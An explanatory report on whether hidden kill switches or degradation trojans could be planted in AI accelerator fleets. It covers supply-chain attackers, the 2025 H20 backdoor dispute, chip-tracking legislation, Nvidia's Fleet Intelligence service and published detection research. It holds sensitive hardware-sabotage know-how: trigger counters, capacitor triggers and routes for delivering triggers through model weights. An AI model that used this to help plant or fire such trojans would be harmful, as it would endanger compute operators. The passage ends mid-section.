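# Kill switches and hidden degradation in AI accelerator fleets: feasibility, firmware alternatives and detection

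## What a hidden kill switch in an AI chip would be

A kill switch in a chip lets someone other than the chip's operator stop it from working. A hidden kill switch is one that the buyer doesn't know about and never agreed to. Someone with access to the chip's design or the factory would have added it, and it would stay inactive until a set date or a signal from outside. Buyers of military electronics have worried about this since at least the 2000s. It became a public dispute over AI chips in 2025, when China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about an alleged remote-shutdown function in its H20 chip. News reports in 2026 also used the term for two things that don't involve anything hidden in an accelerator. One is a hardware watchdog from NVIDIA (2026) that stops misbehaving AI agents. The other is a bill, the subject of Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch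 Bill* (2026), that would let the US government order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems.

### Many copies of one chip

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are familiar examples. A fleet is all the accelerators that one operator runs, often tens of thousands. The chips in a fleet are nearly identical because a foundry, the company that manufactures a chip from another company's design, prints every copy from the same layout. The copies usually also run the same firmware, the low-level software on a chip's own controllers that manages functions such as start-up, power and clock speed. The vendor can usually update this firmware.

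This sameness means that many chips can fail at once. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a fleet holds 20,000 accelerators and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 20 chips fail each day, give or take four or five, and the operator keeps enough spares to replace them. The chance that 10,000 fail together is practically zero. With a flaw in the shared design, failures are no longer independent. Every chip has the flaw, including the spares, and whatever triggers it in one can trigger it in all of them. Large training jobs increase the disruption because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, so a few dead or slow ones can hold up the rest.

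### Trigger and payload

A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a chip's circuitry, made during design or manufacture. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (Cruz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2022) divides it into a trigger, which responds to some condition, such as a date, a count or an input pattern, and a payload, which does the harm once the trigger fires.

*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) gives a small example with three signals. Two, T1 and T2, come from elsewhere in the chip and serve as the trigger. The third, P, carries a result. P passes through unchanged unless T1 and T2 are both 1, in which case the added gates flip it from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. A second version adds a counter, so that P changes only after the trigger condition has occurred repeatedly.

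The counter matters because T1 and T2 alone could coincide too often. If each independently had the value 1 in one out of every thousand clock cycles, they would coincide once in a million cycles, or a thousand times a second on a chip running at a billion cycles a second. A useful trigger has to be far rarer than that. Some trojans have no trigger and are always on. Cruz and colleagues point out that these can stay hidden only if they leave the chip's logical behaviour unchanged and act through something else, such as its temperature or current.

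Two kinds of trigger matter to a fleet operator. A time-based trigger fires on a date or after a certain amount of use. It needs no contact with the attacker, but the attacker has to choose the moment years ahead and cannot call it off. An external trigger fires on a signal, such as a particular message or a pattern in the data. The attacker can then wait, or never act, but the signal has to reach the data centre, and the operator controls most of the ways in.

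*EVHA* (2022), an overview of hardware testing, lists function, performance and reliability as the things a trojan can degrade. In a fleet, an affected chip could stop, slow down, wear out early or compute wrongly. A trojan that stops the chip is a kill switch in the strict sense, while the other effects come from a degradation payload, which does harm without stopping the chip. Wrong results may be the worst of these effects, because hardware can return them without reporting any error, a fault engineers call silent data corruption.

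In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) describe their work as the first on trojans in neural-network hardware. Their trojan made the hardware miscompute by altering an average of 0.03 per cent of the neurons in one layer of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks then classified a chosen input as whatever digit the attacker wanted, while results on ordinary test data did not reveal the trojan. The attacker knew the network in detail because the chip contained one particular trained model. A data-centre accelerator runs whatever model its operator loads, so an attacker at the factory would know much less about what to corrupt. Crude damage therefore seems easier to arrange in advance than a specific wrong answer.

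### Who could plant what

Roughly eight parties can alter an accelerator at some point from its initial design to its daily use. They differ in what they can change and how many chips the change would affect.

The designer comes first and has the most freedom. A company such as Nvidia or Google decides what every circuit does, so a change at this point reaches every chip of that model, and later models if they reuse the same circuits. A single insider might be responsible. Clements and Lao also raise the possibility that a government would press a designer or a foundry to alter products bound for overseas. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) rank the designer as the most dangerous party for trojans, because someone who knows the internals can pick a trigger condition that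 hardly ever occurs. On their severity scale, a plot involving every relevant party scores 10, one without the manufacturer scores 8, and one without the designer scores 6. Rekhi and colleagues make clear that these scores only rank severity and are not measurements.

Chip designers buy some finished circuit blocks, such as those for memory or network connections, from other firms and may not examine every gate inside. A supplier could hide a trojan in such a block and reach every chip that contains it, including chips from rival brands. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (2020) describes the same risk for chiplets, the small dies that manufacturers combine in one package: a rogue at one block supplier or foundry can reach several chiplet vendors. Splitting a fleet between two vendors may therefore not protect a buyer, since the two products may have a supplier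 in common.

An attacker could also corrupt the software that turns a written description of a circuit into gates, and the gates into a layout. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, Areno's 2020 white paper for Intel, describes a corrupted tool that adds circuitry which works properly until it receives one unusual input. In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) count 717 possible attacks through design software and rate 60 of them highly feasible. They carried out three on a set of open-source tools. The 717 come from a classification scheme that combines entry points, design stages and outcomes, so the total reflects the breadth of the scheme more than the danger. Makers of leading accelerators mostly rely on commercial tools, although Hashmat and colleagues note that Cadence, a large commercial supplier, uses open-source components in its products.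 A corrupted tool could in principle affect every design that any customer runs through it. But to be useful to an attacker, it would probably have to recognize an accelerator design and find a good place to alter it without human guidance, which seems hard.

The foundry receives the finished layout as a file and uses it to make masks, the stencils that print the circuits onto silicon. A change to the masks reaches every chip printed with them. Rekhi and colleagues consider the manufacturer a weaker adversary than the designer because it has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where an inspector could find it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It identifies pairs of standard cells, the ready-made logic gates that fill a layout, that do different jobs but look the same in electron-microscope images.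 The pairs are typically a gate and its inverse. Swapping one for the other adds nothing to the layout, and one person at the factory with access to the files could do it alone.

Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to build a backdoor into a small open-source processor. The backdoor gave an intruder extra privileges but did not shut anything down. The manufacturing processes they studied, from 90 down to 28 nanometres, are also much older than those used for current accelerators. But the smallest of them had the most look-alikes, so newer processes may have even more.

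Packaging firms mount the finished die beside its memory and seal the two together. The die's circuits are fixed by then, and Rekhi and colleagues hold that trojan circuits can enter a chip only before this step. *EVHA* still counts packagers and test houses among the possible culprits. The two views are broadly compatible, because a packager could substitute a whole component and a test house could falsify results to hide a trojan that someone else had planted. Around this stage, workers also load keys into the chip and set its electrical fuses, which disable functions that should not be available outside the factory. Areno warns that tampering with the fuses could leave those functions enabled. Such changes affect the batches that pass through one site, which may be a large or small share of a product's units.

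The board maker solders the packaged chip on to a circuit board along with its power supply and other parts. For this stage, Areno describes extra circuitry on the board and look-alike components that work normally until something triggers them. Neither alters the accelerator, but a part that cuts its power can disable it as effectively as a kill switch inside the chip. This tampering would affect one supplier's run of boards. Inspectors may be able to detect a look-alike by its unusual power draw while it is running, so the risk is greatest where people check boards only by eye. Someone who tampers with a shipment in transit could make similar changes, but only to the boards in that shipment.

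The last two parties work with firmware. The firmware signer holds the secret key that the vendor uses to mark firmware as genuine, and a chip with proper protection will not run firmware without that mark. In 2020 Areno warned that much of the firmware on chips in general had no such check. Unlike silicon, firmware can be changed years after the sale and changed back later, so where the check works, whoever controls the key can alter the behaviour of every chip that installs the new version.

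The update channel, meaning the servers and tools that carry firmware to customers, gives an attacker less power by itself. Someone who controls the channel but not the key cannot forge a valid version, though they could hold back a fix or perhaps deliver an old version with a known flaw. Control of the channel does let an attacker choose the victims, from one operator to everyone who takes the update that week.

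### What a planted payload would have to do

An attacker with access to the chip would still need a payload that passes testing, stays dormant in service, activates on enough chips, and has an effect worth the risk of discovery.

Testing is perhaps the easiest of these to get past, at least for an attacker who knows the design. Areno observes that testers usually cannot try every possible input to a component. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. An accelerator contains thousands of such circuits, as well as memory whose contents affect its later behavior. Test engineers therefore check a chosen sample of cases, and a rare trigger has a good chance of falling outside it.

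A hidden trigger is harder to keep dormant in a larger fleet. Once the chips are in service, every hour of work tests them on data that the attacker did not choose. A trigger that would go off by accident only once in 50 years on a single chip would go off about once a day somewhere in the fleet of 20,000. Even a few unexplained failures a week, which might pass for ordinary breakdowns, would give engineers a steady supply of suspicious chips to examine. A time-based trigger avoids this problem, but setting a test machine's clock forward could set it off.

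Then the payload has to fire on enough chips to achieve the attacker's aim. Some chips will be switched off, on a network the signal cannot reach, or running firmware that happens to block the trigger. An attacker may need only a handful of chips to delay one training job, but to take away most of an operator's computing power, they would have to reach most of the fleet at nearly the same time, before anyone can isolate the rest.

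The effect also has to be worth the risk to the attacker. A designer or foundry caught planting a trojan could lose its whole business, and a government behind it would no longer be able to use the trick elsewhere. Dorschel and colleagues stress that nobody can patch or remove a change in silicon. This is bad for the operator, but it also puts the attacker at risk, because the evidence stays in every chip sold and any laboratory with the right equipment can look for it. A sudden shutdown does the most damage but is likely to prompt such a search. A slowdown of two or three per cent might pass for wear or a cooling fault, possibly for years, but it is hard to see who would risk a chip company for it unless the loss built up over a long time or came when small delays mattered a great deal.

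## Checking what has been alleged and what has been shown

Few accusations that chipmakers hide kill switches have come with a chip that anyone could test. The best evidence would be a specific circuit or command, found in a chip bought on the open market, that a second laboratory could also find. Proof that a chip has an undocumented function is weaker, because it doesn't show why the function is there. A claim that a company could build a kill switch is weaker still, because nearly every chip designer could.

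### Two older cases

The story that a kill switch blinded Syrian radar in 2007 is a rumour, and it should carry almost no weight in an estimate of the risk to AI chips. In September of that year, Israeli aircraft bombed a building in eastern Syria that the US government later identified as a nuclear reactor, and Syria's air defences did not stop them. Commentators soon suggested that somebody had sent a code to a hidden backdoor in the radar's commercial chips, and the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum popularised the story in 2008. Nobody has publicly produced the chip, the code or a named witness, and jamming the radar or breaking into the air-defence network would explain the same events.

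A finding from 2012 has much better evidence. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs examined the ProASIC3, a programmable chip that the American company Actel sold for military and industrial use. They found undocumented commands, and the secret key that unlocked them, by sending commands to the chip's test port and measuring its power consumption as it responded. They reported that someone with the key could read out the customer's protected design, alter it or permanently damage the chip.

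Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing in any way to bypass its customers' security and said the function was for factory tests. That may well be true, since manufacturers need some way to test finished chips, and the fuses Areno describes close off such functions before sale. An attacker can use a leftover test function as easily as a planted one, so the motive matters less to a buyer than it might seem. But using this one required a connection to the test port, which usually means physical access to the circuit board. Skorobogatov and Woods showed that a real product contained an undocumented function, but they did not show malice or a way to switch off thousands of chips remotely.

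### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a data-centre GPU that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale there in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and to hand over supporting documents.

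Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the notice in English. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in advanced chips sold abroad, and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. These grounds concern what Congress might require and what Nvidia could build, not anything found in an H20.

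The regulator did not identify the experts, but an earlier Reuters story may be the source. In it, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, said that the technology to track chips after their sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the experts in the story were agreeing with his claim about tracking.

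Such a summons is usually not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs treated it as a possible first step towards a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, about seven weeks after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop its products. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use them to control devices by sending particular signals.

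In August Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the Chinese state, went further than the regulator. It called the H20 unsafe and suggested that hardware backdoors could allow functions such as remote shutdown, according to Notebookcheck's *China-linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips*. The article reports no circuit, signal or measurement that a laboratory could check. It adds that Beijing often uses such accounts to prepare for policy changes, and that doubts about the H20 could push buyers towards Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend.

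Nvidia denied the charge immediately. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, quotes a spokesperson saying the company's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Nvidia's longer statement in August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, extended the denial to all the company's GPUs and argued that such controls would help hackers.

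Nvidia would lose a great deal if a laboratory proved this denial false, but a company with something to hide would probably say the same, so the denial is weak evidence. It also covers only controls wired into the chip, which Nvidia contrasted with software that customers knowingly use for monitoring, bug reports and patches. A firmware update that Nvidia signs and a customer installs falls in the software category, and it could still change how the chip behaves.

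No test showing a remote shutdown of an H20 appears to have become public in the sixteen months since then. Chinese laboratories can get plenty of H20s and have a strong reason to look for a kill switch, though they might miss a rare trigger or keep a discovery secret. The lack of a published finding therefore makes a crude kill switch in the H20 less likely, but it is weaker evidence against a well-hidden one.

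China's next steps were mostly about purchasing. In August 2025, the press reported that officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, particularly for government work. In September, it reported that the regulator had told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Neither measure seems to have come with technical findings. The government might have acted because it believed the backdoor existed, because it wanted to help Huawei, or because it feared what Washington would require next.

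That last fear was reasonable. Less than a week after the summons, Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that US officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to track them better. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the dispute as an early example of the backlash that built-in security features can provoke.

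### What the Chip Security Act would require

The first of China's two grounds is based on the Chip Security Act, a bill that Foster and the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the bill's March text. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for the advanced chips the bill covers when they go to a foreign country or change hands within one. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic site inspections would qualify.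 The department would also write a rule requiring reports whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be or there was evidence of tampering.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists statements from the company that holds the chips and location signals from the chips as alternatives to inspection. Location signals are the most demanding of the three options, because each GPU would have to report when it comes online. Rehman objects that inspections are too weak unless they are unannounced, because an operator could otherwise move the evidence before auditors arrive.

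The provisions that Rehman quotes concern where a chip is, and none requires a way to turn one off. A later version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026), proposed adding chip security to the annual defence bill. Under one clause, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing restricts what a device can do outside a permitted area.) Nor does the section direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

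The clause means that this law would not order a kill switch, but it does not quite ban them, and it leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers unchanged. Under the same amendment, the department must study methods for preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips and may require stronger mechanisms later. A lock that stops a chip from running without permission might fit that description. A court could read the clause as ruling out such a lock, but the wording is ambiguous. The June text is softer than the March text in other respects. For example, under the June text the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, where the March text has "includes".

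The chip industry has publicly objected to the tracking mandates on grounds of feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups also want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, calls this a Catch-22, because the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. It points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and to Nvidia's statement that location checks in software are "technically feasible to develop".

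Foster says that Nvidia was more definite in private. He said in November that the company's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill. But his account is consistent with the prototypes and with what Nvidia has done since. It is less consistent with Nvidia's earlier statement about second-hand Jetson boards, reported in HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*, that it "cannot track products after they are sold". Perhaps Nvidia meant that it had no tracking system at the time.

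The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill in July, and in mid-November the Act was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's version. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that several chip measures could still go into the final defence bill, which the president would find hard to veto. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of them would pass. His estimate is not specific to the Chip Security Act.

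Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This would be a form of remote control, similar to the start-up rule he described to Reuters in 2025. The Chinese regulator's fear of remote shutdown therefore has some basis in American politics, though nobody has shown that an H20 can be shut down remotely.

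### Fleet Intelligence and dependence on Nvidia

While Congress was still debating, Nvidia built a monitoring service that can do part of what the bill would require. Now called Fleet Intelligence, it was announced in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators. The customer installs a small program on each server. The program collects readings such as power draw, temperature, memory bandwidth, errors and the health of the links between chips, along with how busy the GPUs are and which software settings they use. It sends these to an online portal run by Nvidia, where the customer can view the fleet as a whole or by location.

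Nvidia says the service cannot disable a chip because its agent only reports measurements and cannot change a GPU's configuration or operation. The company also promised to publish the agent's source code so that customers could check what it does, which makes this claim easier to test than the general denial of August 2025. An engineer can build the agent from the published code, run it under an account that cannot change settings, and record what it sends. The result would hold only for that version, since a later one could request wider permissions.

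The readings can also indicate where a chip is. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence uses data from the server and the travel time of messages. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives two milliseconds after the request was sent, the server is at most about 200 kilometres away. It is probably closer, because cables bend and equipment adds delay. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to identify a particular building.

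On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions it has sold. Voltgrid News reported that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

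Before the change, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is free and that the announcement matters most to companies doing business in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where new US rules on remote access to GPU servers apply.

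The requirement makes operators more dependent on Nvidia, though mostly not by making their chips easier to switch off. If the agent works as Nvidia describes, someone inside Nvidia, or an intruder in its systems, could not use it to send a command disabling a neocloud's fleet. But the agent does provide current information on which GPUs the neocloud has, roughly where they are, how they are configured and when they are busiest. An attacker who already had a way in, such as a signed firmware update, could use that information to choose victims and time the attack. The portal is therefore worth protecting even if the agent is harmless.

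The operator also loses some freedom to refuse. In December 2025, a company that distrusted the service could choose not to install it. A neocloud that refuses now could damage its relationship with its main supplier and might find it harder to get new chips, support or replacements. None of that stops the GPUs already in its racks, but this may be little reassurance to a company that needs each new generation of chips to stay competitive.

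If a GPU slows down or refuses to start when the reporting stops, Fleet Intelligence works as a kill switch, even if its agent cannot write to the chip. If the GPU keeps working at full speed, the service is a monitoring tool, and the worst immediate result of a lost connection is probably having to explain it to Nvidia or an auditor. An operator can check how the GPUs respond by cutting the agent's connection on a few servers for several weeks, with Nvidia's agreement if the contract requires it, and comparing them with the rest. A later driver or firmware version could make the chips depend on the connection, so it would make sense to repeat the test after major updates and to ask for a contract term under which the GPUs keep running when they cannot reach Nvidia.

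## Judging whether hidden circuitry could switch off or slow a fleet

No laboratory has publicly reported finding a hidden kill switch in an AI chip, so the evidence on whether one could work comes from researchers who designed their own trojans, mostly for small open-source processors. Their results show fairly clearly that a tiny circuit can pass testing and later stop a processor. Whether an attacker could do this to thousands of accelerators at about the same time is much less certain, and most of the difficulty is in the trigger.

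### Counting down to a date

A shared clock signal keeps a chip's circuits in step, and the simplest time-based trigger counts the clock's cycles. At 1.7 gigahertz (1.7 billion cycles a second, about the speed of a data-centre GPU), two years is about 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cycles. A counter with n bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values, so this one needs 57 bits. Counting seconds instead, using a slower signal in the chip, takes only 26 bits, since two years is about 63 million seconds. Either counter would be a tiny addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

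Testing is unlikely to last long enough to reach the end of such a count. Before manufacture, engineers check a design in simulators that run thousands of cycles a second, while the finished chip runs billions. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, a review of defences against hidden circuitry, gives ten million cycles as an example test length, which is a hundredth of a second on a 1-gigahertz chip. Even a 40-bit counter would take about 18 minutes to run out on that chip. Simulating two full years of the 1.7-gigahertz chip at 10,000 cycles a second would take about 340,000 years. Finished chips can be tested at full speed, but no manufacturer tests them for two years before selling them.

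A counter normally sits in volatile registers, which lose their contents when the power goes off, so it measures only the time since the last power cut. Few accelerators are likely to go two years without one, because operators cut the power to replace parts, clear faults and install some firmware updates. An attacker could choose a shorter count, such as 60 days, but each chip would fail 60 days after its own last power cut, so the failures would be spread out.

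The main exception is a new cluster that the operator switches on in one day and leaves running, since all its counters would run out within a day of each other. An operator can prevent this fairly cheaply by cutting the power to a few servers at a time, so that no chip runs continuously for more than a few weeks. The power has to be cut completely, because an ordinary reboot may leave the accelerator's circuits powered. A counter short enough to run out between power cuts might also run out during a long acceptance test.

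In *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, Waksman and Sethumadhavan (2011) built a much faster version of the same idea into the chip. If engineers test a circuit for about a million cycles and it behaves correctly, any hidden countdown must be longer than that. The designer adds a small trusted timer, simple enough to check by hand, that cuts the power to every untrusted unit before a million cycles are up. Just before each cut, the processor saves its place in the program to main memory. After one or a few cycles without power, it carries on from there, while any hidden countdown restarts. At 1.7 gigahertz, the timer would cut the power about 1,600 times a second.

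In simulations, this defence slowed the chip by under 1 per cent on average. Large memories such as caches keep their power during the cut. The trojan cannot save its count in main memory beforehand, because testing would already have revealed the extra write. But only the chip's designer can add this defence, and the designer may be the party the buyer distrusts.

Power cycling also fails against a counter that stores its count in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Waksman and Sethumadhavan suggest switching the unit on and off until any such memory wears out, or opening a few chips to look for it. The later review argues that non-volatile memory is so different to design that colleagues would probably notice an unexplained block of it, except in units that need some anyway. Accelerators have such units, including their electrical fuses, so power cycling protects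 well against a simple counter but less well against a designer who can use those units.

A trigger could also depend on the calendar date. In *Time-Related Hardware Trojan Attacks on Processor Cores*, Kuo, Hu and Lee (2019) considered triggers based on a real-time clock as well as on elapsed time, in a processor with the open RISC-V instruction set. A real date suits an attacker because it survives a restart and is the same for every chip. But an accelerator usually gets the date from its host server, if it gets one at all, so the operator can supply a false date in a test.

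Random timers avoid the need for a long count. In the simplest kind, the trigger has the same tiny chance of firing in every cycle, whatever happened before, so a power cut doesn't set it back. This would make a poor kill switch because the chips would fire at different times. With an average wait of two years, the trigger would fire in about 27 of 20,000 chips on the first day, and in about as many on each of the following days. More elaborate random timers can make the chips fire closer together, but they need to store some state for at least part of the time.

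Designers can search for time-based triggers before manufacture. In *Bomberman*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2021) present a tool that relies on how countdowns behave. A countdown can't repeat a value without a reset, or run through all its possible values without going off. The tool records the values of all the registers, alone and in combination, during ordinary design tests. It rules out any that repeat a value without a reset or run through all their possible values, and engineers examine the rest. It found all six types of countdown that the team planted in four small open-source designs, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2 per cent of the harmless candidates. But a fleet operator can't run it without the chip's source design, and it can't find anything that a foundry adds afterwards.

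### Getting a signal to the chips

Power cuts do not stop an external trigger from working, but somebody has to deliver the signal. A firewall blocks connections that the operator did not request, so the signal would have to arrive in data or programs that the operator lets in, such as web pages in the training data, questions from users, downloaded models and software libraries.

An attacker must get the trigger pattern into the building and have it reach the right circuit unchanged. A language model converts text into numbers that stand for pieces of words, then replaces each number with a long list of learned values. The multiplying circuits receive those values, which an attacker who does not know the model cannot predict. Circuits that only move data, such as memory controllers, may receive something closer to the original bytes. To protect these circuits, Waksman and Sethumadhavan propose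 combining each value with a random number on the way in and removing that number on the way out, so that a chosen pattern never arrives intact.

The effect on a fleet also depends on how many chips receive the signal. A signal hidden in a user's question would typically reach only one server or a small group. Training systems usually split their data among chips, so one poisoned web page would reach a few chips at a time, perhaps weeks apart. A program or a set of model weights is a better carrier, because every chip in a large job may load the same file within minutes. But an attacker who can alter trusted software can probably stop the job without any trojan.

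Cloud companies are particularly exposed because their customers run their own programs and can send an accelerator almost any pattern. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, renting 10,000 GPUs for an hour would cost $20,000, which is very little for a government. But the provider would need to have that many GPUs free, and the attacker would reach only the ones it rented. If a restart revived them, the attack would have interrupted only the attacker's own rental.

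Two papers describe partial ways around the problem of delivering a trigger signal to a hardware trojan. In *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), the attacker slightly alters a model so that a chosen mark in an image produces unusually high values at up to three points inside the model. The trojan then has to check only a few bits at those points, and the extra circuitry can add as little as 0.01 per cent to the chip's area and power use. However, the attacker has to change both the model and the hardware, and the paper covers custom chips for small devices and excludes commercial GPUs. In *Remote Activation of Hardware Trojans via a Covert Temperature Channel*, Dash, Perkins and Gerdes propose using temperature as the signal, which needs no network. In a data centre, that signal would have to stand out from the heat of the accelerators' normal work, and an attacker who could control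 that heat would probably already have access to the cooling or the workload.

The pattern also has to be long enough not to turn up by accident. A pattern of 64 bits has 2<sup>64</sup> possible values, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Suppose that one circuit in each chip compares a fresh random value with the secret one in every cycle, at 1.7 gigahertz. The average wait for a match would then be:

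| Length of pattern | One chip | Fleet of 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 46 hours | 8 seconds |
| 64 bits | 344 years | 6 days |
| 80 bits | 22 million years | 1,100 years |
| 128 bits | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> years | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> years |

A week of random testing on one chip would have only about a 1 in 18,000 chance of hitting the 64-bit pattern, but a fleet would hit it about once a week. Real data are not random, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher. An attacker who can deliver 128 chosen bits need not worry about accidental triggering, and lengthening the pattern takes few extra gates. The review of defences gives a 128-bit value as its example of a strong trigger. A dead man's switch acts when an expected signal stops arriving, so the attacker would have to keep sending the signal for years.

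### A trigger that stores charge

The best physical demonstration of a hidden trigger is a University of Michigan chip described in *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016). Its trigger uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, instead of the usual digital counter. Each time a chosen wire in the processor switches, a little charge moves into the capacitor, and some of it leaks away between switches. The capacitor stays nearly empty if the wire switches rarely, but many switches in quick succession push the voltage past a threshold and activate the payload.

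The team built this into the OR1200, a small open-source processor, and had it manufactured in a 65-nanometre process. One version of the trigger used a wire that switches when a program divides by zero, which ordinary software seldom does repeatedly. The payload changed one stored bit so that an ordinary program gained full control of the processor. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Yang and colleagues demonstrated a takeover, not a shutdown, but they note that the same trigger could work with other payloads, including ones that cause failures or add delay.

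The trigger was about the size of one ordinary logic cell, while a digital version the team designed for comparison needed 91 cells. Five standard programs, run at all six temperatures, did not set it off. In simulation, the trigger used at most 0.5 microwatts and slowed the chosen wire by about 1 picosecond. The processor used about 17 to 24 milliwatts on the five programs, and its clock period was roughly 4,000 picoseconds. Yang and colleagues argue from figures like these that tests based on power, temperature or signal delay would miss the trigger. The argument is convincing for such a small circuit, but they did not try each of those tests on the chip.

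A2 would not work as a trigger set for a particular date, because the charge on its capacitor leaks away within microseconds. Somebody has to run the right instructions on the chip to set it off, so an attacker would have to find a way to deliver them, as with any other external trigger. Power resets give little protection, because the capacitor can refill after the wire that charges it switches about a dozen times.

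Later work offers partial defences. Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, added circuits that count how often certain normally quiet wires switch within a short period. If the count gets too high, the processor pauses to check for tampering. The detector worked on a test chip that contained an A2-type trojan and was made with an older 130-nanometre process, but the designer has to guess which wires to watch.

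In *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design*, Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris (2019) simulated the original A2 circuit and five variants. A published method that searches a finished layout for the original circuit would have missed all five variants, and one of them, which spreads its activity over several wires, might also evade the detector that Hou and colleagues built. The triggers still worked in simulations of a 15-nanometre process, which is much closer to modern chips than A2's 65-nanometre process. Bidmeshki and colleagues think that another method, which traces how signals can flow between the analogue and digital parts of a design, could find these circuits, with some false alarms. That method requires the transistor-level design, which most buyers don't have.

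### A kill switch in simulation

The closest published work to an actual kill switch is a case study in *ATTRITION*, by Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022). They argue that researchers had made trojan detection look too easy by testing it on trojans with randomly chosen triggers. Their program uses reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error) to choose triggers that tests are unlikely to set off. It looks for four signals in the chip that can all take their rare values at once but hardly ever do.

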